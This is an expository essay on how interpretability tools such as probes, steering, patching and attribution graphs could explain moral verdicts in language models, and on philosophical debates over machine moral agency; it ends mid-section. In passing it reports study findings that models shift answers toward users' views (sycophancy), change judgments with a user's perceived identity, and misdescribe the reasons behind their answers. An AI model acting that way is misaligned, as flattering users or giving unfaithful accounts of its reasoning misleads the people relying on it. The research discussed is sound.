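# Mechanistic explanations of moral and religious reasoning in language models

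## What has to be explained, and the tools for looking inside a model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is given the words so far, picks one, and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer users. People ask them moral and religious questions, such as "Is it wrong to lie to a dying relative to spare her pain?" and "Is there a God?" Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's output through the computations inside it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compare this to recovering the high-level algorithm of a compiled program in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

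Asked about the dying relative, a current assistant usually writes a few balanced paragraphs. It might say that honesty sustains trust and that she may have affairs she can settle only if she knows the truth, but that kindness matters too and nobody owes details to a person who has asked not to hear them. It might then conclude, mildly, that the lie is understandable, though a gentle truth would often be better. IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion* describes replies in the same style to a less serious question, whether one may lie to a coworker to avoid embarrassment. Asked "Is there a God?", an assistant might reply that thoughtful people have disagreed for millennia, summarize the main arguments on each side, and add that, as an AI, it has no faith of its own.

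Answers like these involve several things to explain. Some part of the model has to distinguish a lie from a joke, and a deathbed conversation from dinner-party talk. The model gives a verdict and reasons, but the reasons may have played no part in producing the verdict. The "I" in the answer refers to a character, the assistant, and the same model will answer differently if asked to play a Jesuit or an outspoken atheist.

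### From a prompt to the next token

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The question about the dying relative has about fourteen tokens. Each token becomes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, that encodes the token and its place in the prompt. This list is called an activation, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

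The list then passes through a stack of layers, and its running value is called the residual stream. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position separately. Attention consists of many units called heads. A head assigns weights to the current position and all earlier ones, gathers information according to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the algebra. At the word "pain", for example, heads can bring in the information that the sentence concerns a lie and a dying person. Every component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at the last layer is the sum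 of the initial list and all these outputs, leaving normalisation steps aside. It is therefore reasonable to ask how much any one component contributed.

At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Software draws one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. This randomness means the same prompt can yield "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, so a model's verdict on a dilemma is, strictly speaking, the rate at which it gives each answer.

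A model that produces one token at a time can still plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, write rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems, they found that internal features for a candidate rhyme word were active before the model wrote the first word of the line. A model could likewise settle on a moral verdict before writing the reasons that precede it, but finding out whether it does requires an experiment.

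What each component does depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model on a very large collection of books, websites and academic writing, and changes the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. Nobody needs to label anything as right or wrong. But writing about deathbeds, promises and prayer contains many arguments, and a model can better predict the next word of an argument if it represents which considerations usually go with which conclusions. At this stage the model has no settled way of answering questions. It might continue "Is there a God?" as a catechism, a blog comment or an exam paper.

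Post-training narrows this down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare candidate answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* links RLHF to model preferences that are closer to human values, and to sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answers towards what the user already believes. A related method, Constitutional AI, uses a written set of principles to guide the feedback. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), both methods make refusing dangerous requests and complying with policy primary objectives of training.

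In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined pretrained and post-trained versions of models from four families. They concluded that the internal arrangement of moral concepts already emerges from pretraining and that post-training selectively rewires it. It is therefore too simple to say that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training the values.

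### Moral performance and moral competence

"A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" (Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, proposes an influential distinction for describing a system that gives good answers to moral questions. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the two terms to Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion.

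When a person performs well, the ordinary explanation is underlying competence. A language model that performs well may instead be reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem. The dying-relative question is therefore a poor test, because versions of it have long been standard in ethics teaching. The roadmap calls for questions that no model can have seen before and that are designed to mislead a system good at guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of its examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

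A further difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality, is that the right answer depends on many facts at once but should not depend on others. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but less so when the lie protects a surprise party. A good test would therefore vary one scenario, with some changes that matter morally and some that do not, to see which ones change the model's verdict. In the case of the dying relative, the verdict should depend on whether she has asked for the truth, but not on the day of the week.

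Accounts of pluralism, the remaining concern in the roadmap, differ somewhat. UAB Reporter describes it as variation in moral norms between cultures and domains, which might call for culturally specific tests. Freire and colleagues consider it the most serious of the three issues and describe it as a property of the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and lack a stable one. If they are right, it is unclear whose competence a test would measure.

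There is decent evidence that current models fail the easier half of such tests, where nothing relevant changes. The roadmap cites a study in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply. Libert and colleagues tested nine frontier models as agents in three scenarios, each requiring a single decision. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a leak. It has been instructed to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, keeping all relevant facts and figures the same, combined them with five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times. Rewording alone changed the rate at which a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points at one level of stakes,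 and no model behaved coherently across all three scenarios.

Ninety-nine points is the worst case, so we can infer little from it about the typical one. Stability is also a low bar, since a model that followed a rule of never acting would meet it without considering the details of any case. Libert and colleagues accept this. They present their measures as a minimum standard, and a separate condition in their test catches some such rules. Still, if a verdict flips when only the wording changes, it cannot be based on the morally relevant facts alone.

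Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more positive, judging that current systems are probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human. That may well be true of their answers, but existing tests mostly examine answers. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, objects that evaluations concentrate on whether a model matches human judgments, which measures performance. By contrast, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone told IBM Think that these systems do not reason morally because they output the most plausible continuation of a prompt. This conclusion is also premature, because "predicts the next token" describes the task that models are trained to do and leaves open which computation they use to do it. A model could do it by looking up similar passages or by weighing harms and promises internally.

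May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he allows that future ones might be. Some writers define competence more strictly. Freire and colleagues note that if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. The roadmap's less demanding definition is more useful here because it makes competence a claim about causes, namely that the model must give its answer because of the relevant considerations. Experiments can test claims about causes inside a program, and several tools exist for doing so.

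### Tools that read activations

The simplest tool is the probe. A researcher gathers labelled texts, say a thousand descriptions of lies and a thousand of honest statements, runs the model on each, and records the activation at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations and measures its accuracy on texts not used in training. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer in an easily accessible form, but not that later layers use it, as Freire and colleagues stress. They also describe an experiment that went further. Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, found a representation of the board in its activations, and then altered that representation, which a probe does not do. The alteration changed the model's behaviour, which showed that the model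 was using the information.

A difference-in-means direction is cruder than a probe and often just as handy. Take two classes of text, A and B, and write h for an activation. The direction is the mean activation on one class minus the mean on the other, scaled to length one:

v_raw = mean of h over A − mean of h over B

v = v_raw / ‖v_raw‖

The projection of any new activation onto this direction is a single number,

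s = v · h,

which measures how far the activation lies towards A. Yu and colleagues built their directions like this from short moral scenarios. They took the activation at the last token of each scenario and averaged it over ten runs.

Suppose a toy model's activations have only two entries, and average (3, 1) for texts about harm and (1, 1) for neutral texts. The difference between these averages is (2, 0), which has length 2, so the unit direction is v = (1, 0). If a new text produces the activation h = (2.5, 0.4), its projection onto v is 1 × 2.5 + 0 × 0.4 = 2.5. Projections onto v average 3 for harm texts and 1 for neutral texts, so a probe using this direction with a cut-off at the midpoint, 2, would classify the new text as harm-related.

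What the number measures depends on the two sets of texts. If every harm text mentions a weapon and no neutral text does, the direction may track weapons rather than harm. Yu and colleagues reduced this risk, but did not eliminate it. In some of their comparisons, they contrasted moral violations with breaches of convention in the same format. They also checked their directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

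Probes and mean differences find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Into it go activations from a large and varied body of text, and training produces a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, such that a few of them at a time nearly add up to any given activation:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Here each f is the strength of one feature on the given text, b is a constant, and most of the f values are zero. In the toy space, (2.5, 0.4) is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1), and one feature might respond to harm and the other to formality. Real dictionaries contain far more features than the activation has entries. According to the leading account, the extra features are needed because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

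The features have no labels at first. To label theirs, Yu and colleagues ran 50,000 web documents through a model, collected the passages on which each feature was most active, had GPT-5.1 write a short description, and had people check it. Each label is an interpretation of examples, and even the strongest examples don't always make clear what the feature responds to. A feature labelled "lying" may respond to the word, to accusations, or to courtroom drama. Yu and colleagues sensibly treat the labels as a convenience and base their conclusions on what happens when they change the activations.

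### Steering and patching

Steering adds a direction to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The coefficient α sets how far the activation is pushed along the direction, and a negative value pushes it the other way. In the toy example, α = 2 moves the new text's activation from (2.5, 0.4) to (4.5, 0.4), and α = −2 would move it to (0.5, 0.4). The remaining layers then compute on the altered activation, which changes the text the model produces or the probability it assigns to each answer. If the verdict on the deathbed lie grows harsher as α rises and milder as it falls, the direction can influence the verdict.

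The toy example also shows what steering adds to a probe. If the later layers computed the verdict from the second number alone, the probe would still separate harm texts from neutral ones, but steering along (1, 0) would not change the verdict. If steering does change the verdict, the later layers must be sensitive to the first number in some way.

But an effect from steering does not show that the model ordinarily uses that direction to reach its verdicts. At 4.5, the steered text is well beyond the average harm text, which is at 3, and strong enough steering can put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. A result is easier to trust if the steering is moderate, the effect changes smoothly with its strength, and a check confirms that the model's other abilities are intact.

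Activation patching avoids part of this problem by inserting values that the model produced on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart, and measures how far the output shifts from "Rome" to "Paris". Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the model represents the difference between the two landmarks.

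A moral version would pair the question about lying "to spare her pain" with the same question about lying "to get her money". Suppose the model outputs a mild verdict on sparing pain and a firm "yes, it is wrong" on getting money. If an activation from the money prompt, placed in the pain prompt, makes the firm verdict more probable, that activation carries information about the motive that affects the verdict. One could run the same procedure on a pair that differs only in the day of the week. Any effect on the verdict would then count against competence in Haas and colleagues' sense, and the procedure would also locate that effect inside the model.

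Patching finds only the components that handle what differs between the prompts. Both moral questions are in English and involve a deathbed and a deception, so patching will miss the components that handle those shared features, even if the verdict depends heavily on them. The results also hold only for the kinds of prompt in the experiment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits patching with "definitive causal claims", which is fair for one pair of prompts on one model, but overconfident if applied to how the model judges lies in general.

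### Attribution graphs

A patching sweep shows where a difference matters, but not how one step leads to the next. To trace those steps, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic use attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model got from one prompt to one output token. To build a graph, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates the MLPs' outputs using 30 million features. They hold the attention patterns fixed from the original run and add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Then they compute how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, discard the weak links, and group related features by hand.

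In their introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to finish a sentence by naming the capital of whichever state Dallas is in, and it correctly outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A direct route from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this two-step inference. Since the graph describes the substitute, it is a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

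This is roughly the kind of explanation one would want for a moral verdict. It would trace the steps from deception, to a person who would suffer, to a judgment, and show any shortcut from "lie" to "wrong". Such explanations are hard to get. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph does not explain why a head drew on "dying" rather than "relative". A graph also covers only one prompt, while a view about lying, if a model has one, should appear across many.

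### Correlation, sufficiency and necessity

Researchers say that all these tools find the part of a model "responsible" for some behaviour, but "responsible" can mean three things. An activation may be correlated with the behaviour, meaning that the two vary together, which is what a probe detects. It may be sufficient, meaning that putting it in place produces the behaviour, or necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it.

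Heimersheim and Nanda explain why these are not interchangeable. Patching can run in two directions. Denoising tests sufficiency by taking an activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour, inserting it into a run on a prompt that does not, and checking whether the behaviour appears. Noising tests necessity by inserting an activation from the prompt without the behaviour into the run that has it and checking whether the behaviour breaks.

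Suppose a model outputs "wrong" only when one component has detected deception and another has detected a selfish motive. Denoising, which restores one signal at a time, misses both components because the other signal is still absent. Noising, which disrupts one signal at a time, finds both because the model needs both signals to output "wrong". Now suppose that either signal alone is enough. Denoising then finds both components, while noising finds neither because the remaining signal still produces the same output. In either case, a researcher who ran only one kind of patch could miss both components.

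Two independent routes do occur in practice. Transformers contain backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual head. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of what was lost. A component can therefore do most of a job and still look nearly dispensable when removed. Sufficiency can also mislead, because it is easy to achieve late in the network. An activation near the last layer already reflects the results of every earlier step, so inserting it restores the verdict without showing how the model reached it.

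Steering does not fit neatly into this scheme. If pushing a model's activations along the harm direction turns a mild verdict harsh, then a push of that strength is enough to change the verdict. Testing whether the model's ordinary verdicts depend on the direction requires removing it and seeing how they change.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore requires a pattern of results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation (knocking the component out) destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that many published circuits, the sets of components proposed as the mechanism of some behaviour, fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. Those circuits mostly concern tasks such as working out which of two names completes a sentence, which are far simpler than answering a question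 about lying to a dying person.

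## Whether a mechanism rules out an agent

If these tests one day succeeded and researchers could fully trace an assistant's verdict on the deathbed lie from the prompt to the last token, people would still disagree about whether the assistant was a moral agent, and neither side's argument would prove as much as its supporters want. Some would say that no agent reached the verdict, because additions and multiplications produced it. Others would answer that a complete account of a human brain would look just as mindless, and that nobody stops blaming or thanking people because they have brains.

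### The exclusion argument

Philosophers first applied the argument that a mechanism rules out an agent to human minds. Raatikainen (2018) dates the underlying problem to the 1640s, when Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia challenged Descartes's view that an immaterial mind moves the body. Most philosophers have since given up immaterial minds, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that the problem now concerns mental properties. Even if a decision is a pattern of firing neurons, it is unclear how the fact that the pattern is also a decision makes any difference to what the hand does.

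Jaegwon Kim sharpened this into what he called causal-explanatory exclusion. In a passage that *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes, he wrote that "there can be at most one complete and independent causal explanation" of any single event. He allowed an exception for overdetermination, where two causes would each have been enough, as when two bullets reach the heart together. For a language model, the argument would run like this:

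1. The computation, together with the random draws that pick the tokens, is a sufficient cause of the answer.
2. An event with a sufficient cause has no other independent cause, except in cases of overdetermination.
3. The answer is not a case of overdetermination.
4. Therefore no moral consideration, and no choice by the model, caused the answer.

The claim about computation is safe, because anyone with the weights, the prompt and the random draws could in principle run the program again and get the same answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers can have near-complete knowledge of the algorithmic facts about an AI system, which nobody has about a brain. Knowing those facts falls far short of understanding them, but the argument only requires that the sufficient cause exist. Setting overdetermination aside is also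 reasonable, since it would be a strange coincidence if the arithmetic and a separate act of judgment agreed on every token.

The conclusion does not follow, because what the model represents need not be "independent" of its computation. Suppose the model represents the relative's wish to hear the truth as a pattern in the residual stream, and this pattern makes the verdict harsher. The representation of her wish is then part of the computation, and someone who cites the pattern is describing the same cause as someone who cites the represented wish.

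Kim anticipated this move. He argued that if a pain depends on a neural state, the neural state is likely to pre-empt the pain and leave it with no causal role. This treats the pain and its neural basis as competing causes, but *Kim on Causal Exclusion* objects that Kim never says precisely what a complete, independent cause is. The argument may also apply too widely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* considers whether it extends to biology, economics and geology. If it does, rivers do not carve valleys, because the particles in the water already account for all the erosion. Most people would reject the exclusion principle before they accepted that conclusion.

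### The reply from the human brain

The usual reply is that human moral judgment also has a mechanism. Neural events cause people's moral judgments, but people still make those judgments for moral reasons, so a mechanism does not by itself rule out such reasons.

The assumption that neural events are sufficient causes of human verdicts is well supported, but nobody has traced a moral judgment neuron by neuron, and a dualist will reject the assumption. Some philosophers also dispute that people judge for moral reasons, because they think the exclusion argument succeeds or that nobody is ever truly responsible. These philosophers can consistently deny that a model is a moral agent, but their reasons apply equally to the model's user.

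If both assumptions hold, the reply removes one objection to machine agency but provides no evidence for it, since thermostats have mechanisms too. A critic may say that brains have something a model lacks, such as feelings or consciousness. That may be right, but it is a different objection, based on a missing property rather than the existence of a mechanism.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr's account of explanation helps show why an algorithmic description of a system need not compete with an agential one (in terms of reasons and goals). Marr proposed that an information-processing system needs to be explained at three levels. The computational level states what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

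When a chess program moves its queen, the move can be described at three levels. At the computational level, the program is finding a move that wins. At the algorithmic level, it is searching a tree of positions and picking the branch with the highest score. At the implementational level, transistors are switching. "It moved the queen because that wins" and "it moved the queen because that branch scored highest" can both be true, since searching the tree is how the program finds winning moves.

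The deathbed verdict could work in the same way. An agential description might be that the assistant judged the lie wrong because the relative had asked for the truth. The matching algorithmic description would be that a representation of her request combined with a representation of deception to make "wrong" more probable. Marr did not design his levels for questions of agency, and the agential description goes beyond his computational level because it attributes a reason. But it is compatible with the algorithmic description, just as describing a move as the winning one is compatible with describing the tree search that found it.

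A higher-level description can also capture what a lower-level one misses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, borrows the example of a squirrel that reliably reaches a bird feeder by different routes. Explaining its success by muscles and neurons alone requires a different account for each route, but the squirrel's goal and its sense of the layout explain them all. Chalmers expects algorithmic explanations to predict an AI system's behaviour better in many cases, but thinks we can explain why it acted by citing its goals and beliefs. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a further level to describe how a model settles into a mode of response and resists leaving it, though he says this hypothesis still needs testing.

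Whether the agential description is true still depends on the algorithm. If the chess program chose its moves at random and happened to win, it would be false to say that it made a move "because that wins", however natural that sounded.

### Mechanisms that undercut moral reasoning

Two assistants could both judge it wrong to lie to the dying relative to get her money. The first assistant's verdict might depend on representations of the deception, the motive and the loss to her. The second's might depend on the word "money" occurring near the word "dying", or on the fact that the user writes like someone who disapproves. Researchers could explain both verdicts completely, but only the second explanation would undermine the claim that the assistant reasons morally. The first would support that claim, since a system that responds to the morally relevant facts would work in roughly this way.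 The second would show that the assistant would condemn a conversation about money for her medicine just as firmly if the same cue were present.

We already judge people's decisions by what they are based on, even though neurons produce all of them. Nobody stops respecting a judge's sentence on learning that neurons processed the defendant's record to reach it. But the sentence loses its authority if it was based on the defendant's surname instead.

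There is evidence for incidental causes of this sort in models. Yu and colleagues review studies of "moral mimicry", in which a model's justifications change with the perceived identity of the person asking, and "moral hypocrisy", in which its judgments of particular cases do not match the principles it endorses. An apparent factual belief can also depend closely on wording. Chalmers describes work in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if its belief had changed, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

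Causes that seem incidental to a moral judgment can be relevant to it. Word choice can be evidence of intention, and a question about withholding a diagnosis may deserve a different answer if a nurse asks it. Moral theories also disagree about which facts are relevant. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would call a liar's motive irrelevant to whether the lie was wrong. Researchers therefore have to state in advance which facts they regard as relevant, which is partly a moral judgment. Real mechanisms will probably also mix relevant and incidental causes. For example, a model might use vocabulary as a proxy for harm that works well enough in ordinary cases.

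Responding to relevant facts is also not enough to make something an agent. A smoke alarm responds to a fact of great moral importance.

### Continuation, role play and models of agents

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) gives the fullest recent case that models continue text without having reasons. He argues that moral responsibility requires commitment. We can ask someone to answer for deceiving a friend, but not for harm they cause during an epileptic seizure. Commitment requires states that mean something to the agent who has them. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly reads 22°C is only broken, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it.

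Keshet holds that a transformer's outputs have meaning only in the way a thermometer's reading does. Training fits the model to statistical regularities in text, and the random draw that varies its answers makes them unpredictable but does not amount to a choice. He extends this to reasoning models, which write intermediate steps before answering. Such a model may generate several explanations and keep the most frequent, but on his account it does not recognise any of them as a reason. It can generate a claim that one ought to keep promises, and later a justification for breaking one, without any capacity to reconcile the two.

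Keshet's case rests on transformers lacking certain properties rather than on exclusion, and it is the better argument. He allows that meaning for an agent may have a physical basis, and that free will does not require a break in the chain of causes. But he relies too heavily on how developers train transformers. He writes that training involves no sampling, which is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, where the training algorithm scores answers the model has generated. He also concludes that statistical correlations, and not responsiveness to reasons, govern the output. Like Cofone, he infers too much about a model's computation from its task of predicting text. These objections do not refute his claim about meaning for the system itself, but it is hard to see what measurement would count for or against that claim. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* reaches a related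 conclusion, that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, while granting that readers can still acquire true beliefs from the models' outputs.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, attribute the appearance of agency to the characters a model plays. They distinguish these characters from the simulator, which is the model together with the sampling procedure, and write that the simulator "has no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense". They illustrate role-play with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object need not settle on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, a conversation narrows down which character is speaking without the model having settled on one.

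On this view, the assistant's disapproval of the lie belongs to the role the model is playing. Shanahan and colleagues focus, however, on models before fine-tuning, and say that fine-tuning may start to break down the distinction between simulator and character. They also note that the chatbot could commit to its object by recording it in a hidden monologue, which a reasoning model has room to do. A system that is playing a role can still do harm, because a character with access to a bank account can send real money.

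They take no position on whether the model represents its characters internally. However, Andreas (2022) claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting text sometimes infers the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever is likely to have written it, and that these inferred states then cause what it generates.

Andreas demonstrates this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. No document is labelled with its author's type. Andreas trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to predict the text. After five of a document's ten propositions, a linear probe could recover the author's type from the network's activations with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for first-type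 authors, it generated propositions from their set 89 percent of the time. He also cites an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The value of a single unit came to indicate whether a review was favourable, and fixing that value controlled the tone of new reviews.

Andreas denies that the encyclopedia network is an agent, since its beliefs change from one document to the next and each belongs to an author it is modelling. Writers of moral text on the web also disagree, with some condemning every lie and others putting kindness first. A model of such authors could predict them better by using incidental cues, because a user's vocabulary is informative about which verdict that user would write. This may partly explain moral mimicry.

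### Attributing beliefs from behaviour or from internals

Daniel Dennett thinks that what goes on inside matters much less. To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as having beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what makes sense in light of them. Dennett holds that if this works reliably over a wide range of situations, the thing has beliefs and desires, and no particular neuron or activation needs to correspond to any one of them. Keshet objects that a useful prediction does not make the beliefs meaningful to the system.

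Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains a compromise that Chalmers proposes. A state is a "quasi-belief" if it meets a definition of belief like Dennett's, whether or not it is a real belief. For example, Congdon writes that Claude seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the bearer of such states is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. But moral questions expose a weakness in judging by behaviour alone. Because of the facsimile problem, Dennett's intentional stance can predict a model's behaviour equally well whether or not the model weighs considerations, until someone finds a case in which the two kinds of model behave differently.

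Realists about representation look for the difference inside. Yetman offers four conditions that together suffice for an internal state R to represent a feature z, such as harm to the relative. R must carry information about z, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to z, and R must play a causal role in that behaviour. The information is mutual information,

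I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where H(R) measures how unpredictable R is and H(R | z) how unpredictable it remains once z is known. If R is on for exactly the half of all texts that describe harm, I is one bit; if R is unrelated to harm, I is zero. Yetman compares the remaining conditions to using a map of Toronto. The map also carries information about the ink in the factory that printed it, but this plays no part in how anyone navigates, so the map does not represent the ink. In terms of the tools described earlier, a probe can establish the information, while steering and patching are needed for the rest.

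Yetman argues that models meet these conditions in at least some cases, but takes no position on whether they have beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. Their second test for beliefs and desires is whether a model has dispositions to act.

Chalmers argues that researchers should look for more than active concepts. A model with active concepts of killing and humans might be representing "kill humans" or "do not kill humans", and even a complete proposition could be a belief, a goal or a mere supposition. He therefore proposes "thought logging", a record of a system's attitudes towards propositions over time, ideally with its reasons for holding them. Current methods fall well short of this, since probes can detect some belief-like states but do not obviously extend to goals,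 and sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. To avoid arguing over whether machines have minds, he uses a broad notion of attitude under which even a thermostat has the goal of reaching a temperature. This makes attitudes easier to attribute, but having a goal in this broad sense is not evidence of moral agency.

### What depends on the choice

In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes people take towards one another. When we take the participant attitude, we resent an insult, feel grateful for a kindness and ask for an explanation. When we take the objective attitude, we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. The Open University gives a child and an addict as examples of people towards whom the objective attitude can be appropriate, because who or how they are makes them not fully responsible. Strawson thought that determinism, if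 true, would not put everybody in that position, because we suspend resentment on account of some incapacity in the person, and having one's actions caused is not an incapacity.

Suppose an assistant gives the family cruel advice. Someone with the participant attitude asks it to justify itself and might accept an apology. Someone with the objective attitude reports a fault, expects the developer to retrain the model, and blames the developer if it does not. Keshet favours the second response and places responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Either attitude can be mistaken. If people treat a mere product as a participant, a company may escape blame for it, and users may trust advice for which no one is accountable. If they treat a system that does respond to reasons as a mere object, they may train it to stop raising an objection that they should have answered.

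The choice does not settle how people should treat the system for its own sake. Freire and colleagues distinguish moral agency, which means acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility, from moral status, which concerns whether something can itself be harmed. An infant, for example, has moral status without moral agency. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also questions the assumption, shared by supporters and critics of machine agency, that agency is a property a system has or lacks. It draws on the view that commitments exist only where people hold one another to account. If that view is right, activations alone cannot show that a system is an agent, though they can show whether it can keep track of its commitments.

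### Four observable marks

Some of these disagreements are about words, or about consciousness, and no experiment on a model will resolve them soon. Others have consequences that researchers can observe. Four marks distinguish the positions:

- Moral considerations cause the verdict. Changing whether the relative asked for the truth changes the answer, and so does changing the model's representation of that fact.
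- Verdicts are stable under irrelevant rewording.
- Stated reasons are faithful, meaning that the reasons in the answer are the ones that produced it.
- Values persist across characters and contexts. A concern for honesty remains when the model plays a Jesuit, or when it is sending emails instead of discussing a dilemma.

A model can give stable verdicts without responding to the facts if it follows a fixed rule such as never acting. It could also respond to the right facts and then write an unrelated justification. Libert and colleagues mention a companion proposal that assesses competence by whether a model's justification survives critical scrutiny, but a justification can survive scrutiny without having influenced the verdict.

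None of the positions comes with this list attached, so the requirements below are inferences from what each one claims.

| Position | What it would attribute | Marks it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical continuation | A responsible agent | All four, plus states that mean something to the system itself |
| Role play | An agent behind the characters | Values that persist across characters |
| Models of agents | The beliefs and goals of an inferred author | Considerations that cause the verdict, within one document |
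| Intentional stance | Beliefs and desires | Stable verdicts, and values that persist as widely as the attribution does |
| Realism about representation | Representations of moral facts | Considerations that cause the verdict, and stability |
| Attitudes from internal evidence | Beliefs and goals | Considerations that cause the verdict, and stability for a settled belief |

Keshet's position depends most on models stating their reasons accurately, because an agent who answers for an action has to be able to say why it acted. Chalmers does not need models to do this. He says that relying on what models write is limited, citing evidence that they misdescribe their reasons, and examining their internal states is a way around that limitation. He also suggests that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt lacks a stable belief and may have something closer to a belief relative to a context.

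Persistence across characters is the hardest mark for the role-play view to explain. If a model kept a value whatever character it played, and steering showed that the same internal state sustained it each time, it would be hard to maintain that nothing lay behind the characters. If values change completely with the character, Andreas's account still stands, and so does Chalmers's account of a quasi-agent limited to one conversation, since neither requires the whole model to have a single set of values. Most of the positions also give weight to whether moral considerations cause what a model does, but testing this requires first establishing whether models represent those considerations at all, as distinct from the words that usually accompany them.

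## How moral concepts are encoded

Yu and colleagues looked for moral considerations inside 14 models using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account which holds that moral judgment draws on several partly separate concerns. Their version has five: Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity, which covers purity and disgust. A rival account reduces them all to perceived harm. Honesty is not one of the five, so the theory fits the deathbed lie imperfectly. The theory is practical to use because it comes with categories and test material that psychologists have already tried out on people.

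### A direction for each foundation

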